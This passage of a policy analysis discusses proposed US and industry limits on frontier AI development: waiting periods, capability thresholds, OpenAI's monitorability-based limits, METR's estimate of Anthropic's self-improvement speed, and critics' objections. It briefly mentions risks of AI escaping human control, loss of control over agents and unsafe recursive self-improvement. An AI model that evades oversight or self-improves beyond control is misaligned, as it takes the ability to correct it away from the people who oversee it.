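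Legislators would have to close some gaps. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the wait as applying to a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, so Harrow might avoid it by dividing one large advance into several small ones. An exemption for safety research, which Anthropic has given itself under its own shorter wait, would raise another problem. A better method for monitoring or correcting a model may also make the model more useful, and somebody would have to decide whether work on that method counted as safety research.

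### How close this comes to a licence

Amodei did not use the word "licence" for developers, and parts of his outline are plainly not licensing. A fixed waiting period would delay developers without requiring them to get permission. The power to block a model resembles the one in the FRONTIER Act but could apply more widely, because his standard of "unacceptable" risk is a lower bar than the Act's "imminent catastrophic" risk.

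The safety thresholds are closer to a licence. If the company itself judges whether its safeguards have kept up, the fifth element would put something like Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy into law. If an agency has to confirm this before training can continue, the company in effect needs a licence for each new level of capability.

The same is true of the compulsory tests. Suppose Harrow submits a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 1 April, but the agency is still testing it in May. This is a licensing system if Harrow has to wait for the agency to finish, and a power to block if Harrow can release the model in the meantime. Amodei's outline leaves that choice to legislators. But his proposal comes much closer to requiring permission before development than anything Anthropic had proposed before, and in some respects it goes further than the licence Altman described in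 2023, which mainly covered models and their deployment.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but set it at 14 days. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

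The company used the time to move staff to safety work, including more than 100 people in the latest round, and to build restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is high for a company that had already claimed strong protection for its weights, though Amodei thinks AI tools are finding similar numbers across the industry.

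The hurry was partly due to a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of the study, so readers cannot fully check it.

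The finding matters because Anthropic had planned much stronger security and monitoring for about that speed. In August it had said its models had not yet reached that speed.

The delay deserves some credit. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, but in the autumn it held back anyway while Google released four Gemini 4 models in about a month. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length, judges its own progress and can end the delay when it likes. A 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants Congress to impose. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which doesn't support the fear that shareholders would punish caution, though one morning is very little evidence.

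### OpenAI proposes a limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. They proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become. These limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

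They argued that even a model that shares its developers' aims perfectly might be beyond anyone's control if nobody could understand what it was doing, a point most safety frameworks lack. On this argument, the first threshold should depend on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model does.

OpenAI would measure capability largely by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Companies split text into tokens differently, so their models' perplexities aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each needing 750 bits to encode it. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8 (2^3), while one that splits it into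 200 has 3.75 bits per token and a perplexity of about 13.5. Measuring bits per character would remove that difference, provided everyone used the same text.

Perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged this and the difficulty of comparing laboratories. A threshold based mainly on perplexity would therefore have the same weakness that o1 exposed in training-compute thresholds. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity, though, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

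Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, backed by a new international organisation. The new essay repeats the proposal for a limit but leaves out the organisation. OpenAI has not withdrawn its September request for mandatory federal rules, so it may still expect governments to take part. Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" in the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

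| Proposal | What it covers | What would let a developer proceed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayapal's framework | AI companies, not yet defined; high-risk systems | A charter; approval of each high-risk system | Congress or the charter authority; federal testers |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Federal safeguards for the first; nothing for the second | Congress and a federal agency |
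| Amodei's outline | New frontier models | A risk assessment, tests, a wait of 60 to 90 days and sufficient safety | Agencies or licensed testers, with details open |
| OpenAI's essay | Models that reach a capability threshold | Evidence of sufficient safeguards | Standards shared among developers; no enforcer named |

### Are the speed limits too weak?

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said Amodei's policies would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full recursive self-improvement. In remarks repeated by Common Dreams, he added that nothing in them would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. His point holds for the 90-day waiting period, which would allow four successive models a year even if each brought a much larger advance than models do now. Leading developers already release several models a year.

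In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic. Under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, six waits would add at most 84 days. Under the 90-day rule it wants in law, they would add up to 540 days, or about a year and a half, which is close to the extra year or two of research that Amodei asked for in September. The objection is therefore very strong against Anthropic's own rule but less strong against the proposed law. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step".

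Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, think regulators cannot judge models case by case because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They say a testing regime might give companies "a stamp of approval" while they carried on as before. Anthropic admitted in February that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders, which somewhat supports this view.

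If they are right, their objection also applies to Jayapal's approvals and to any licence. It is a reason to prefer a general halt with a simple cap on computation, which doesn't require judging individual models. But a ban based on abilities, like the Sanders-Casar bill, would require the same tests, since officials must decide whether a system has those abilities. Amodei could reply that a waiting period works without a reliable test, and that embedded evaluators learn things no test would show.

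Mowshowitz thinks the laboratories have given the evaluators access, but not to everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write one risk assessment for the regulator and keep its real policy elsewhere, as he says Anthropic did under SB 53.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the essay very good but said he did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He wrote that the only federal bill the company had promoted was its own October draft, which did none of what Amodei now wanted. Only weeks earlier he had called that draft "pretty reasonable", so he had become more critical of the company. His claim that everything about its lobbying fits a wish for as little oversight as possible goes too far, since Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before OpenAI said anything favourable about it.

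But Bullock proposed a fair test, which is to write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities as chief executive.

### Concentrated power and the race with China

Critics on the other side think the proposals give too much power to officials or established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his view that the established companies, with their many lawyers, would write the rules and shut others out.

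The first complaint does not account for the defined process that Amodei wants regulators to follow, though how well that process works depends on the courts that enforce it. Anthropic had reason to know this after the export controls in June. The second complaint is the same regulatory capture objection raised in 2023, and the answers given then still apply.

Hot Air, a conservative site, argues that the evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Its tone is hostile, but shared funders and friendships are a real problem in a field this small. METR's study provides evidence for both sides, since METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, but Anthropic decided how much of the reasoning the public could see. These ties would matter less if a public body assigned the evaluators and reviewed the redactions.

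The objection about China is harder to answer. Freedom Bunker's writer asks sarcastically whether China would adopt the same speed limit. Amodei estimates the American lead at roughly 6 to 12 months and says it leaves room for reasonable precautions, especially if Congress tightens export controls on chips. At Harrow's modest speed-up, three generations a year would mean losing about 90 days annually, so a lead of that size would last two to four years if the rival gained no ground in other ways.

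That estimate gets worse as self-improvement gets faster. A 90-day wait sets a developer back most when its new model would speed up research tenfold, which is also when a rival that doesn't have to wait would gain the most ground. The wait therefore works best if there is only one developer, or if an agreement covers all of them. The Common Dreams writer who wants licences before share sales thinks such an agreement is possible, because the most advanced chips come from a few factories and large data centres are hard to hide. But after meeting President Xi in September, Trump said of cooperation, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

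### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act is one of their plans. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and to create an independent safety agency. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

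Other proposals are less drastic. Senator Maria Cantwell would require prompt reports of incidents, including loss of control over agents and unsafe self-improvement. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, enters the House with a plan for independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them. Senator Mark Warner wants the standards agency NIST to lead a process for testing models.

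Public opinion is on their side. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though voters who are angry about data centres do not necessarily support a licence. The Democrats have not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill or whether it should override state laws.

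President Trump, who has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, could also veto a charter requirement, a ban or a compulsory waiting period. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. With everyone present, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. If Jayapal's charters took the form of ordinary acts of Congress, Trump could veto those too.

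Congress can make AI rules harder to veto by putting them into a bill the president needs. Trump vetoed one such bill, the annual defence bill, in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. Proposals with Republican sponsors have the best chance of winning enough votes to override a veto. By mid-November Obernolte's FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy are sponsoring a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

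Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property and censorship. That might produce a law, but probably not one that requires developers to get permission first. A veto would not stop states from passing stricter rules. Congress has even less power to bring about the halt that MIRI wants, because only the president can negotiate it with China.
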